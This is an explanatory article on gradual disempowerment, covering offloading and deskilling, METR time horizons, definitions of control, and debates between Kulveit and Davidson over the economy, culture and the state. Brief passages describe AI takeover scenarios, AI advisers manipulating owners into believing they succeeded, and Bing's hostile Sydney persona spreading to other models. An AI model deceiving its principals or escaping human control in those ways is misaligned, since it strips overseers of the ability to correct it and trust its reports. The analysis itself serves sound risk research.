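# Fears that people will lose control over thinking and society to AI: the forecasts and how they are tested

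## What people fear, and how much is already delegated to AI

Many researchers and commentators expect people to hand over more of their thinking and deciding to artificial intelligence (AI), until they no longer control their own lives or institutions. People would give up their influence gradually, without any machine seizing power, usually because a machine does some job better or more cheaply than they do. Most of the current debate concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the "agents" that companies build from them. Agents are programs that take a goal, use software tools and work through many steps without a person directing each one.

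The forecast is usually called gradual disempowerment, after a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements of human work and judgement. The idea stayed mostly among specialists until 19 October 2026, when the reporter Shaun Raviv presented it to a general audience in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. Raviv began with the personal assistants that Meta, Google and OpenAI had been releasing, and one researcher told him this was "a civilization-scale problem". Another interviewee, Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, said gradual disempowerment was his biggest worry. He added that many people feel powerless about it because any solution would need the whole of society.

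Within a day, Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, retold the CBS interviews for the technology site Futurism and added varied examples. Some people ask a chatbot to plan everything, and their acquaintances mock them as "meat proxies". Hikers followed a route planned by an AI and got stranded on a dangerous mountain. Students let a chatbot do their thinking. In the most extreme example, companies that keep their human staff go out of business because their rivals automated.

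These examples support different claims. A student who lets a chatbot write an essay does less of the thinking, and a hiker who follows a chatbot's route without looking at a map makes fewer of the decisions. A worker whose employer no longer needs her may think and decide as well as ever but have less influence, because nobody has to listen to her any more. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others, so a finding that people have lost a skill does not by itself show that they have lost control.

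Psychologists call the student's habit cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to do mental work. Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, points out that older tools each took over one kind of mental work: people used notebooks to remember things, calculators to do sums and maps to find their way. A chatbot can also summarise, come up with ideas and recommend a decision.

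Offloading a task need not involve deference, which means accepting another's judgement in place of one's own, whether or not one could have judged for oneself. Someone who asks a chatbot to list ten mortgages and then compares them has offloaded a search, but would be deferring if they simply signed whichever one it put at the top. Deference can be sensible, as when a patient takes the dose her doctor prescribes. Steven Shaw, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, co-wrote the paper that introduced the phrase "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's output without scrutiny. He told Pillay that surrender begins when "you're just following".

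People ultimately fear losing agency, the capacity to set their own goals and act on them. A man exercises agency when he decides to retrain as a nurse and enrols on the course. Groups can have it too, as when a village votes to keep its school open and raises the money. The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which people check, correct or stop what an AI system does. For example, an office manager might read the replies a chatbot has drafted to customers and discard the bad ones before they go out.

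### Older versions of the fear

The fear of losing control to machines is much older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter entitled "Darwin among the Machines". He predicted that machines would come to rule the world because people would keep improving them, generation after generation, much as breeders improve livestock. He expected the machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, without cruelty and probably in comfort. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a scholar makes the same case in a treatise, warning that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". The treatise alarms his compatriots so much that they scrap their advanced machinery.

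In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, talk to one another through screens and depend on a single Machine for food, air and company. They distrust first-hand experience and prefer ideas that have passed through many other minds. Over the generations, each technician comes to know only a small part of the Machine, until nobody understands all of it. People complain when it starts to fail but then get used to the faults, and they die when it stops.

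Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), brought the subject into science. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he warned that people who pass their decisions to a machine remain responsible for them, and that a small group could use such machines to control everyone else. A decade later, in an essay for the journal *Science*, he added that people may be free in principle to criticise and correct a machine but still do it too late, like a driver who sees the wall only when the car is about to hit it.

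Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA (1966), a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists proposed automating therapy along the same lines. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he predicted that people would come to regard judgement as a kind of calculation, and would then see no reason to keep computers from making decisions that call for human wisdom. He added that institutions already relied on programs so large and so often patched that nobody understood them, which left nobody answerable for what the programs did.

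In a more recent fable, the blogger Scott Alexander's "The Whispering Earring" (2012), which Pillay retells, an earring gives its wearer advice that is always better than the wearer's own ideas. Nothing breaks down, and the wearer lives an unusually happy life, but after death the parts of the brain that handle higher decisions are found to have withered. Readers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, and much of the disagreement about AI is over a similar question.

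The forecast is no more likely to be true because the fear behind it has lasted 160 years. The fear may have lasted because it is insightful or only because it makes a good story. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a sceptical history of the term, the linguist Bender (2026) argues that technologists who talk of thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. The fiction she lists includes Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot". Its robots revolt and kill nearly everyone, which is a different fear from Forster's.

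### No plot and no moment of loss

For most of 2026 the public argued about the kind of ending Čapek imagined. In September, the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that the dispute over such scenarios had intensified after several executives endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons. In CBS News' television report *AI risks*, experts discussed AI that teaches itself to become smarter and bots "going rogue". The starkest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned of this outcome for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would bring "an unprecedented catastrophe".

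A sudden takeover requires an AI system that is both able and disposed to outmanoeuvre people, while a gradual loss of control requires neither. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that modest improvements in AI would be enough, "without any coordinated power-seeking", because the systems only have to outcompete people at the work people now do. This could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

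Suppose a housing office is months behind and lets software sort its applications. The software sorts well, so the office has it draft the decisions too. The clerks sign nearly every draft, so the office halves the number of clerks. Each step shortens the queue, and a reasonable manager would take it. Some years later, the staff can no longer process applications by hand, and they can't say when the office stopped deciding who gets a flat.

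In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American think tank, called agency "the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value" and said there might be no dramatic moment at which people lose it. The loss might even feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to be getting easier. He would therefore watch trends, such as how often people override an AI's recommendation. A gradual loss of this kind would be harder to identify afterwards than a takeover, which would be a distinct event.

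The same evidence can also make one forecast less likely and the other more likely. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that today's AI agents are too unreliable to take over anything, and that this unreliability makes gradual loss of control more likely. He compares them with Waymo's driverless taxis, which first became dependable in a restricted part of suburban Phoenix with new roads, a grid layout and good weather. Skorburg expects most ways of making AI reliable to involve reorganizing human work to suit it, and this worries him more than an AI rebellion does. If he is right, many years without a rogue system would not be evidence against gradual loss of control.

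### How far delegation has gone by late 2026

More than a billion people now use AI. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, less than three years after its release. People use it for wedding toasts, tax returns and, Pillay reports, processing the trauma of war.

The size of the jobs has grown along with the number of users. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The standard measure is the time horizon, which the American nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the humans took. In simplified form the curve is

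p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of around 50 minutes. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a person, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

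The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can run unattended; agents usually finish several times faster than a human would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the human times come from people new to the project, such as a fresh hire or a freelancer, and that the tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on every task.

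The exact figures are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The growth rate is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

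The bigger doubt for these fears is whether the results carry over to work that nobody can mark automatically. AI models still lag in judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google found in their in-house work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long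 as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

All these figures concern what AI can do, but people depend on AI before it is reliable. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studied how people use AI, using more than 80,000 responses. Pillay reports that nearly half of the lawyers mentioned experiencing its unreliability first-hand, and lawyers were also the group most likely to say that it had helped them make decisions.

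## Losing a skill and losing control are different things

A driver who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to read a map. She has lost a skill, but she still chooses where to go and usually gets there, so it would be odd to say she has lost control of her journey. Most writing about losing control to AI contains no definition of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably.

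Each part of the definition rules something out. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever people do. A lottery winner does not control the draw, because he cannot win reliably. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C but is not in control, because somebody else chose the temperature.

Chin and colleagues call the means of reaching a goal a system. They write f(g, s) = yes when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. For a town that wants safe tap water, the system includes the treatment plant, the pipes, the staff and the budget. The town controls a goal g if it has a system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. It may control the price of its water but not the quality. So it makes little sense to ask whether "the town" is in control without specifying the goal and whether "the town" means the residents, the mayor or a contractor.

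### What it takes to control a water supply

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, involved failures of all four, and AI had nothing to do with it. In April 2014 Flint began taking its drinking water from the Flint River to save money. The water corroded the pipes, and lead from them reached people's taps.

A town must first be able to set goals and change them later, which it can't do if its council is deadlocked. It can also get stuck with an old goal. Suppose it buys expensive software that keeps the cost of water treatment as low as possible, and the residents later decide they would rather pay more for better water. The town can't act on that decision if the software can't be adapted and the town can't afford to replace it. In Flint, emergency managers rather than the residents' elected representatives chose the river, as Michigan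 Public (2016) reported from the findings of an official task force.

The town also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Staff test the water, decide how much of each chemical to add, add it and test again. The loop fails if they only sample taps in new houses, which have no lead pipes, if they see a bad reading but can't agree what to do, or if they decide correctly but the valve jams. In Flint, Michigan's health department prolonged the water crisis because it was slow to analyse its own data and did not understand them properly. The task force also found that one discussion among officials should have led to a "full and comprehensive review" of the city's water. According to SBAM, the state's small business association, the officials disregarded it because of the cost and because others kept assuring them that the water was safe.

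A working loop is of little use if the town has too few ways to respond. In the 1950s the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby argued that a system needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it can face, which he called requisite variety. A plant that copes with ordinary rain may not cope with a flood, and a test that takes a week is too slow for contamination that spreads in an hour. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do. A town might own a backup pump, for example, but have a rule against paying overtime to run it. Flint's treatment plant, by contrast, was not ready to operate full time.

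Finally, the goals of the different parts must fit the goal of the whole. A contractor may care mostly about profit, which does no harm as long as it profits by supplying clean water. If the town pays for every sample that passes, the contractor has a reason to sample the cleanest taps. In Flint, saving money conflicted with keeping the water safe. But strict rules that stop operators from cutting corners may also stop them from improvising in a flood.

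These requirements overlap, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. Flint's missing review was both a failure of sensing and a conflict between cost and safety. The list is therefore more useful for working out what went wrong than for counting failures. The definition is also so broad that missing a train counts as a loss of control. How serious a loss is depends on whether it also blocks higher-level goals. A commuter who misses a train can catch the next one and still get to work, but a patient who misses the last organ transport of the night may not get another chance.

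A harder problem is that people can adjust their goals to what they can get. If a town's residents stopped hoping for drinkable tap water and were content to buy bottled water, they would be setting attainable goals and reaching them. Chin and colleagues can reply that the residents have given up a higher goal, such as cheap and healthy living, but this reply works only if the residents still hold that goal. Anyone who uses the definition has to look at what people wanted before as well as what they want now.

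### Control of the machine and control of everything else

Official documents often use "loss of control" in a narrower sense. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase to mean that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. The report classes this as a malfunction. It puts "risks to human autonomy" separately, under systemic risks, alongside labour market effects, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development think tank.

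An organisation can lose control of an AI system and suffer very little. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy ruled out. The airline lost control of what its chatbot told people, but not of its flights or its prices in general.

A company can also keep control of an AI system and lose control of something it cares about more. Chin and colleagues give the example of Klarna, a payments company that introduced an AI assistant for customer service. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, and it resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for staff. Klarna cut back sharply on hiring and its workforce shrank. The service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna still controlled the assistant,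 but it had lost some control over the quality of its service by letting go of people who could deal with the difficult cases.

People can lose control because of AI even when they don't use it themselves. A court that can check one doubtful piece of evidence may be unable to check hundreds of AI-generated fakes, and it then loses control of its proceedings. Cases like this are why Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without AI "gaining control".

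AI systems could also gain a great deal of power without people losing any. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over other people from the power to do things. When one person gains illegitimate power over another, the second person necessarily loses out. But when a researcher cures cancer, both the researcher and the patients become able to do more. So an argument that AI will become powerful doesn't establish that people will become powerless without a further step, such as AI systems taking resources that people need.

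The philosopher Bales describes three kinds of human disempowerment. He was writing about AI systems that seize power, but all three could also come about gradually. *Domination* means being subject to someone else's illegitimate power. He contrasts this with the power of a basketball coach, who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the capacity to build a good life, for instance because they can't get food or shelter or form friendships. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

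All three can happen on a small scale with a town's water supply. If a private company could cut off the water at will and answered to nobody, it would dominate the residents, arguably even if it never did so. Residents who can't get safe water to drink or cook with are partly incapacitated. If the water is excellent but nobody in the town has any say over where it comes from or what it costs, the residents are disenfranchised, though they may be comfortable.

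The comfortable town is closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, at least at first. They argue that AI can weaken both explicit controls, such as voting, and the implicit control people have because institutions need them. Surveys showing that people are well off and satisfied would be weak evidence that this isn't happening. Bales imagines a more extreme case, in which people run a flourishing Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. He leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, because he thinks that depends partly on whether it would be bad.

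### Why losing a skill can be harmless

Hardly anyone in the examples so far has lost a skill. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of disempowerment, argues that deskilling is not in itself disempowering. By its definition, a person is disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Its example of harmless deskilling is a person who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains access to GPS. She still knows where she is and can go where she wants.

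Sharma and colleagues also separate outcomes from capacities. Suppose somebody wants to save a forest from a development project and is short of time, so she asks an AI to draft her comment to the planning authority. The draft misstates her position and she submits it anyway. She can still write an accurate comment herself, but the one she submitted did not express her values. By their definition, she was disempowered without losing any skill. They accept that deference can be right, as when children defer to their parents, and consider it a problem when it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that a person's own values don't support.

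The GPS example is good, but it depends on GPS working. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. A warship that loses the signal may have to keep sailing, while a motorist can pull over and ask for directions, so hardly anyone thinks motorists should learn celestial navigation too.

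Sharma and colleagues' definition also leaves out much that Chin and colleagues would include, because it concerns how people act within their circumstances, however bad those are. By this definition, a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values, even though he can achieve very few of his goals. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem that narrows the actions open to people. A study using their definition could therefore find that nearly everyone was empowered in a society where people had almost no influence.

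It helps to sort cases by skill and control separately.

| | Control kept | Control lost |
|---|---|---|
| Skill kept | A water chemist checks the doses that the software proposes and corrects them when they are wrong. | The chemist can still see that a dose is wrong, but her managers follow the software and ignore her. |
| Skill lost | A sailor can no longer navigate by the stars, but he reaches the port he chose by GPS. | The software fails during a flood, and nobody at the plant remembers how to run it by hand. |

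The chemist who corrects the software works the way most organisations say they want. The sailor has lost a skill he may have enjoyed and been proud of, but he still gets where he is going. If somebody jams the signal in fog, he loses control of his voyage, even though his navigation skill hasn't changed since that morning.

People who warn about deskilling usually have in mind a case like the plant in the flood. On the dry days before the flood, the staff had control, or seemed to, and they may not have noticed that they were forgetting anything. Checking only the water quality would have revealed nothing wrong.

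The ignored chemist's case is the easiest to overlook because nothing is wrong with her abilities. Managers have long ignored skilled people. Before the space shuttle Challenger took off in January 1986, engineers warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers launched anyway, a seal failed, and all seven astronauts died. The engineers would have passed a test of their skill, and more training would not have helped them.

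The managers may ignore the chemist because the AI software has been right more often than she has. If so, the town may have better control of its water than before, even though the chemist has lost her influence over it. That loss may be worth it, depending on whether the software keeps serving the residents' goals and whether anyone can still overrule it when it doesn't.

### When losing a skill does cost people control

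A lost skill leads to lost control when people needed the skill to judge the machine, to take the task back or to bargain.

The ability to judge an AI's output comes closest to the exception Sharma and colleagues make, that deskilling disempowers people when the lost skill was integral to seeing the world accurately or acting on their values. Checking a result often takes much less skill than producing it. Anyone can tell whether a key opens a door, for example. But lead in water has no taste, so residents can't tell good treatment from bad without a test and someone who understands it. Skills of judgement therefore matter most where mistakes are hard to see. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, says society would benefit from making some skills "non-negotiable", such as being able to verify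 a calculation, write clearly and analyse information.

Being able to take a task back matters when the machine breaks down, its owner raises the price or people change their minds about what they want. Chin and colleagues consider delegation harmless if whoever does the work is reliable and the lost skill seldom matters. The time available to take over matters too. A town with three days of water in its tower has time to borrow engineers from its neighbours, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects in a storm has to rely on the skills she still has. It would make sense to require the pilot to practise flying by hand, and to let the town rely on an agreement with a neighbouring town, provided that town has kept its own engineers.

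Bargaining power works differently, because it depends on other people needing the skill. Workers who can threaten to leave have some influence over how their employer behaves. Matt Beane, who studies work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that when factory machinery took over tasks, the people whose work had centred on them were left with fewer jobs, usually at lower pay. According to the magazine, AI also lets people with little training do skilled work, which drives wages down. A plant operator who still knows how to run the plant loses her bargaining power once the town can run it without her.

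The operator's loss may not hurt the town, since residents might pay less for their water. It becomes a wider problem if the same thing happens to most people at once, because governments and companies have less reason to listen to people whose work they don't need. Tests of what people can do without AI can't show how likely that is, because it depends on the economy and politics.

If none of these conditions holds, losing the skill gives no reason to think that anyone has less control. It may still be a pity, because people enjoy being good at things and a craft can be worth keeping for its own sake.

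### Haven't people always depended on specialists and tools?

Most people can't purify water, set a broken bone or repair a boiler, but they don't usually feel they have lost control of their lives. They depend on people who can, and on tools that somebody else made. Chin and colleagues, who are worried about AI, accept much of this. Few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but they can buy matches, which have made them better at lighting fires. Losing a skill can leave a person able to do more overall if she gains something better in exchange and can count on having it.

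One answer is that AI is a different kind of tool. Kirschner, in *Offloading?*, argues that a notebook only stores what people write, so they still do the thinking, while a chatbot can decide what to write. He calls handing over the thinking itself "outsourcing", to distinguish it from cognitive offloading. The difference in what people practise is real, but he applies the distinction inconsistently. He lists calculators among the tools that leave thinking to their users and later gives them as an example of outsourcing. Even a consistent distinction wouldn't show that people lose control when they outsource their thinking. A patient who outsources her diagnosis to a doctor usually ends up with more control over her health.

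People already depend on specialists for skills they lack. When a patient relies on a doctor, other doctors have the same skill and can give her a second opinion. She can also go to court, and her doctor can lose his licence. Flint's residents relied on experts in the same way, and officials wrongly assured them that their water was safe. In 2015 engineers from Virginia Tech tested the water and found lead, and a local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, showed that more children had high levels of lead in their blood since the city switched its water source. Flint returned to its old supplier that October. The residents did not need to be able to test for lead themselves, but they needed someone outside the organisations that had failed them who could.

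That protection would weaken if AI replaced the specialists as well as helping their clients, and would weaken further if the people checking one AI system relied on another with the same faults. By late 2025 three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied an estimated 88% of the language-model services that businesses build into their own software. Chin and colleagues warn that decisions once made by many people, who made different mistakes, could come to share the mistakes of a few similar models.

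The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a person has lost control whenever she can't do something without AI. It is much weaker against the claim that a society has lost control when hardly anyone can do that thing without AI and those who can have no way to make themselves heard. Evidence about individual users mostly bears on the first claim, which past experience with tools already gives people reason to doubt.

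### Who is harmed, how to measure it and what would help

Deskilling first harms the people who stop practising or never learn. Students and junior staff are especially at risk because they have the most left to learn. Loss of control can harm people who have never used the AI system, such as anyone who drinks the town's water. It can also leave users unharmed if the system works for them at everyone else's expense.

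To measure deskilling, researchers can take the AI away and test how well people do without it, as they have done with doctors who look for growths in the bowel. They also need to compare the results with those of people who did not use AI, or with the same people's results before they used it. Jacob Sherson, who directs the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight", which is a good reason to record people's abilities before they start using AI. To measure control, someone has to find out whether people can still reach their goals and change them. At the water plant, that might mean asking the council to change what the software aims for, counting how often a chemist's objection changes the dose, or switching the software off for a day when a mistake would do no harm.

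Training and practice are the obvious remedies for deskilling. Beane wants companies to design AI systems that build users' skills from the start. Keeping control requires other measures: contracts a town can get out of, backup staff, a choice of suppliers, and someone with the authority to say no. Chin and colleagues suggest giving AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and reducing their role or even removing them if they do worse than the people they replaced. A town that wants that option has to keep the chemist on staff and in practice, and give her the power to overrule the software.

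## The forecast that society hands over control step by step

In a paper posted in January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if whole economies, cultures and states could run without most people. A town that can run its waterworks without its operators has less reason to listen to them. That July, a leading AI conference published a shorter version of the paper under a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

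They make six claims. They call a system, whether a machine or a government, "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want.

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. People keep them aligned in two ways: by deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and by doing the work and thinking that the systems need.
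3. If the systems come to need less human work and thinking, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people. AI may collect those rewards more efficiently than people do, which would make the results worse.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble can spread. Economic power can buy political influence, for example, which can bring more economic power.
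6. If several systems drift at once, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually unable even to keep themselves alive.

The authors call this last outcome an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential. They don't claim that today's institutions are just, only that needing people makes those institutions serve them better. A reader can accept the first three claims and still reject the sixth.

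### Why institutions serve people at all

When people vote, strike or boycott a company, they are trying to change what an institution does. Kulveit and colleagues call this explicit alignment. Implicit alignment happens without anyone trying. A woman who buys a coffee on her way to the office isn't trying to steer the economy, but farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because she has money, and she has money because somebody needs her work.

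Governments also need people as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a totalitarian regime needs people to staff its secret police, and a police officer can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their citizens for money and armies.

Every society so far has needed its people's labour, so nobody has seen how institutions behave without that need. This makes implicit alignment easy to overlook, as the paper says, but also makes its strength hard to estimate. Governments that needed educated workers built schools and extended the vote, but they were also responding to religious movements, wars and ideas about rights. Nobody can tell from history how much of the good treatment would remain if the need for workers disappeared.

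### The economy, and who owns the AI

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Most economic activity consists of people making things for other people.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI could compete for nearly all mental work, including the jobs people would otherwise move to. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand work over to AI because their rivals do, and because firms can copy a trained AI system quickly, while training a person takes years. Employing people also brings legal duties, such as minimum wages and safe conditions, that mostly don't apply to software. Expecting automation can speed it up, because a firm that expects AI to do its accounts in five years may stop training accountants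 and then need the AI.

People could keep their formal powers throughout the handover but lose too much by using them. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, imagines a company board that tries to overrule its AI systems and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from the more severe absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay well off or even get richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because producers find it more profitable to supply AI than people. They might, for example, get entertainment almost free but be unable to afford housing.

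Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity, as an invented example shows. Suppose an economy starts with 60 units of wages, 35 units of other income and 5 units of activity run by AI. Wages and other income grow by 2% a year and the AI-run part grows by 25%, so after t years wages are 60 × 1.02^t and AI-run activity is 5 × 1.25^t.

| Year | Wages | Other income | AI-run activity | Total | Wages as a share of the total |
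|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 100 | 60% |
| 10 | 73 | 43 | 47 | 162 | 45% |
| 20 | 89 | 52 | 434 | 575 | 16% |

After 20 years, workers earn nearly 50% more than they did at the start, and nobody has taken anything from them. Wages exceed the AI-run part for the first 12 years, so a worker might reasonably think that little had changed. (The figures are rounded.)

The result depends heavily on 25% growth for two decades. At 10% a year, wages would still be about half of the total. The example also assumes that AI doesn't affect wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task, so early pay rises wouldn't be very reassuring. If food, land and energy doubled in price over the 20 years, workers' wages would buy about a quarter less of them than before, and the poorest might already be in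 trouble in absolute terms.

The table's most important omission is who owns the AI income. If everyone held an equal stake in it, people would have all 575 units between them and be much richer. If a thousand families owned it, they would receive three-quarters of all income. If the government took half and shared it out, people would receive about 217 units, more than twice their wages. Humanity as a whole loses influence only if AI systems keep the money, or if the human owners can't control how it is used.

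In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who has also studied how AI could help a small group carry out a coup, bases his main economic objection on ownership. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but he thinks the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition would push their pay down towards the cost of running them, because companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could tax anything the systems earned above that. He also doesn't see why competition would lead to AI systems owning property, since an owner can let her AI invest unsupervised and still keep the profits. He expects a few people to become extremely powerful rather than everyone to lose power.

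Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that it is hard to own the right things while technology is transforming an economy. His paper cites the writer Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. The co-author also noted that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter answered that rules against investing restrict AI systems at least as much, so the rules would concentrate wealth among well-placed people.

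Davidson's argument is stronger on this point. The aristocrats lost power to other people, so Millidge's example shows that owners can lose power, but not that humans as a group can.

People could still own nearly everything on paper but control very little if their advisers deceived them. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) imagined investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use their profits to affect the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Davidson expects owners to have truthful AI advisers that would warn them.

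### Culture without human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture, including beliefs, habits, art and media, as something that evolves. Recipes, religions and political ideas have always needed living people to pass them on. Useful ones often spread because they helped the people who adopted them. Ruinous ones tended to die out with the communities that followed them, which loosely limited how harmful a culture could get. If AI systems write, circulate and read most cultural content, an idea can spread without helping the people who follow it.

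They offer a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers covered them, and companies trained later models on the text. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in unrelated systems, including one from Meta. The harm was slight, and much of the material spread because people found Sydney funny or alarming. The case therefore shows that AI systems can help preserve a piece of culture, but it doesn't show that they can sustain one that people dislike.

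The paper's example of relative disempowerment in culture is Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human art could likewise flourish while people had little influence over the direction of culture as a whole. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would produce culture mainly for one another, or draw people into ideological battles they barely understand.

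Davidson thinks the point about lost limits on culture is a great one, but he expects consumers to keep culture in check as long as they have the money. He thinks those who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are doing well. Kulveit replies that culture largely determines what consumers want. As an example, he says that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing debate in America, and even Elon Musk's opinions, although the people running them have almost no money.

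That example shows that influence doesn't always follow wealth, but this is a narrower point than Kulveit needs, because the people behind those accounts post what their readers already like to share. Another commenter made the related objection that if AI can produce engaging material very cheaply, groups that favour human interests might hold people's attention with only 1% of the content, provided people like what they say. Neither side has much evidence about what happens when the content is far more persuasive than anything people have seen.

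### States that live on something other than taxes

A government depends on its citizens to pay taxes, provide security, and run the administration and courts. AI could weaken all three dependencies at once. Software could generate much of the taxable income and do clerks' work, while surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace police and soldiers who might refuse orders.

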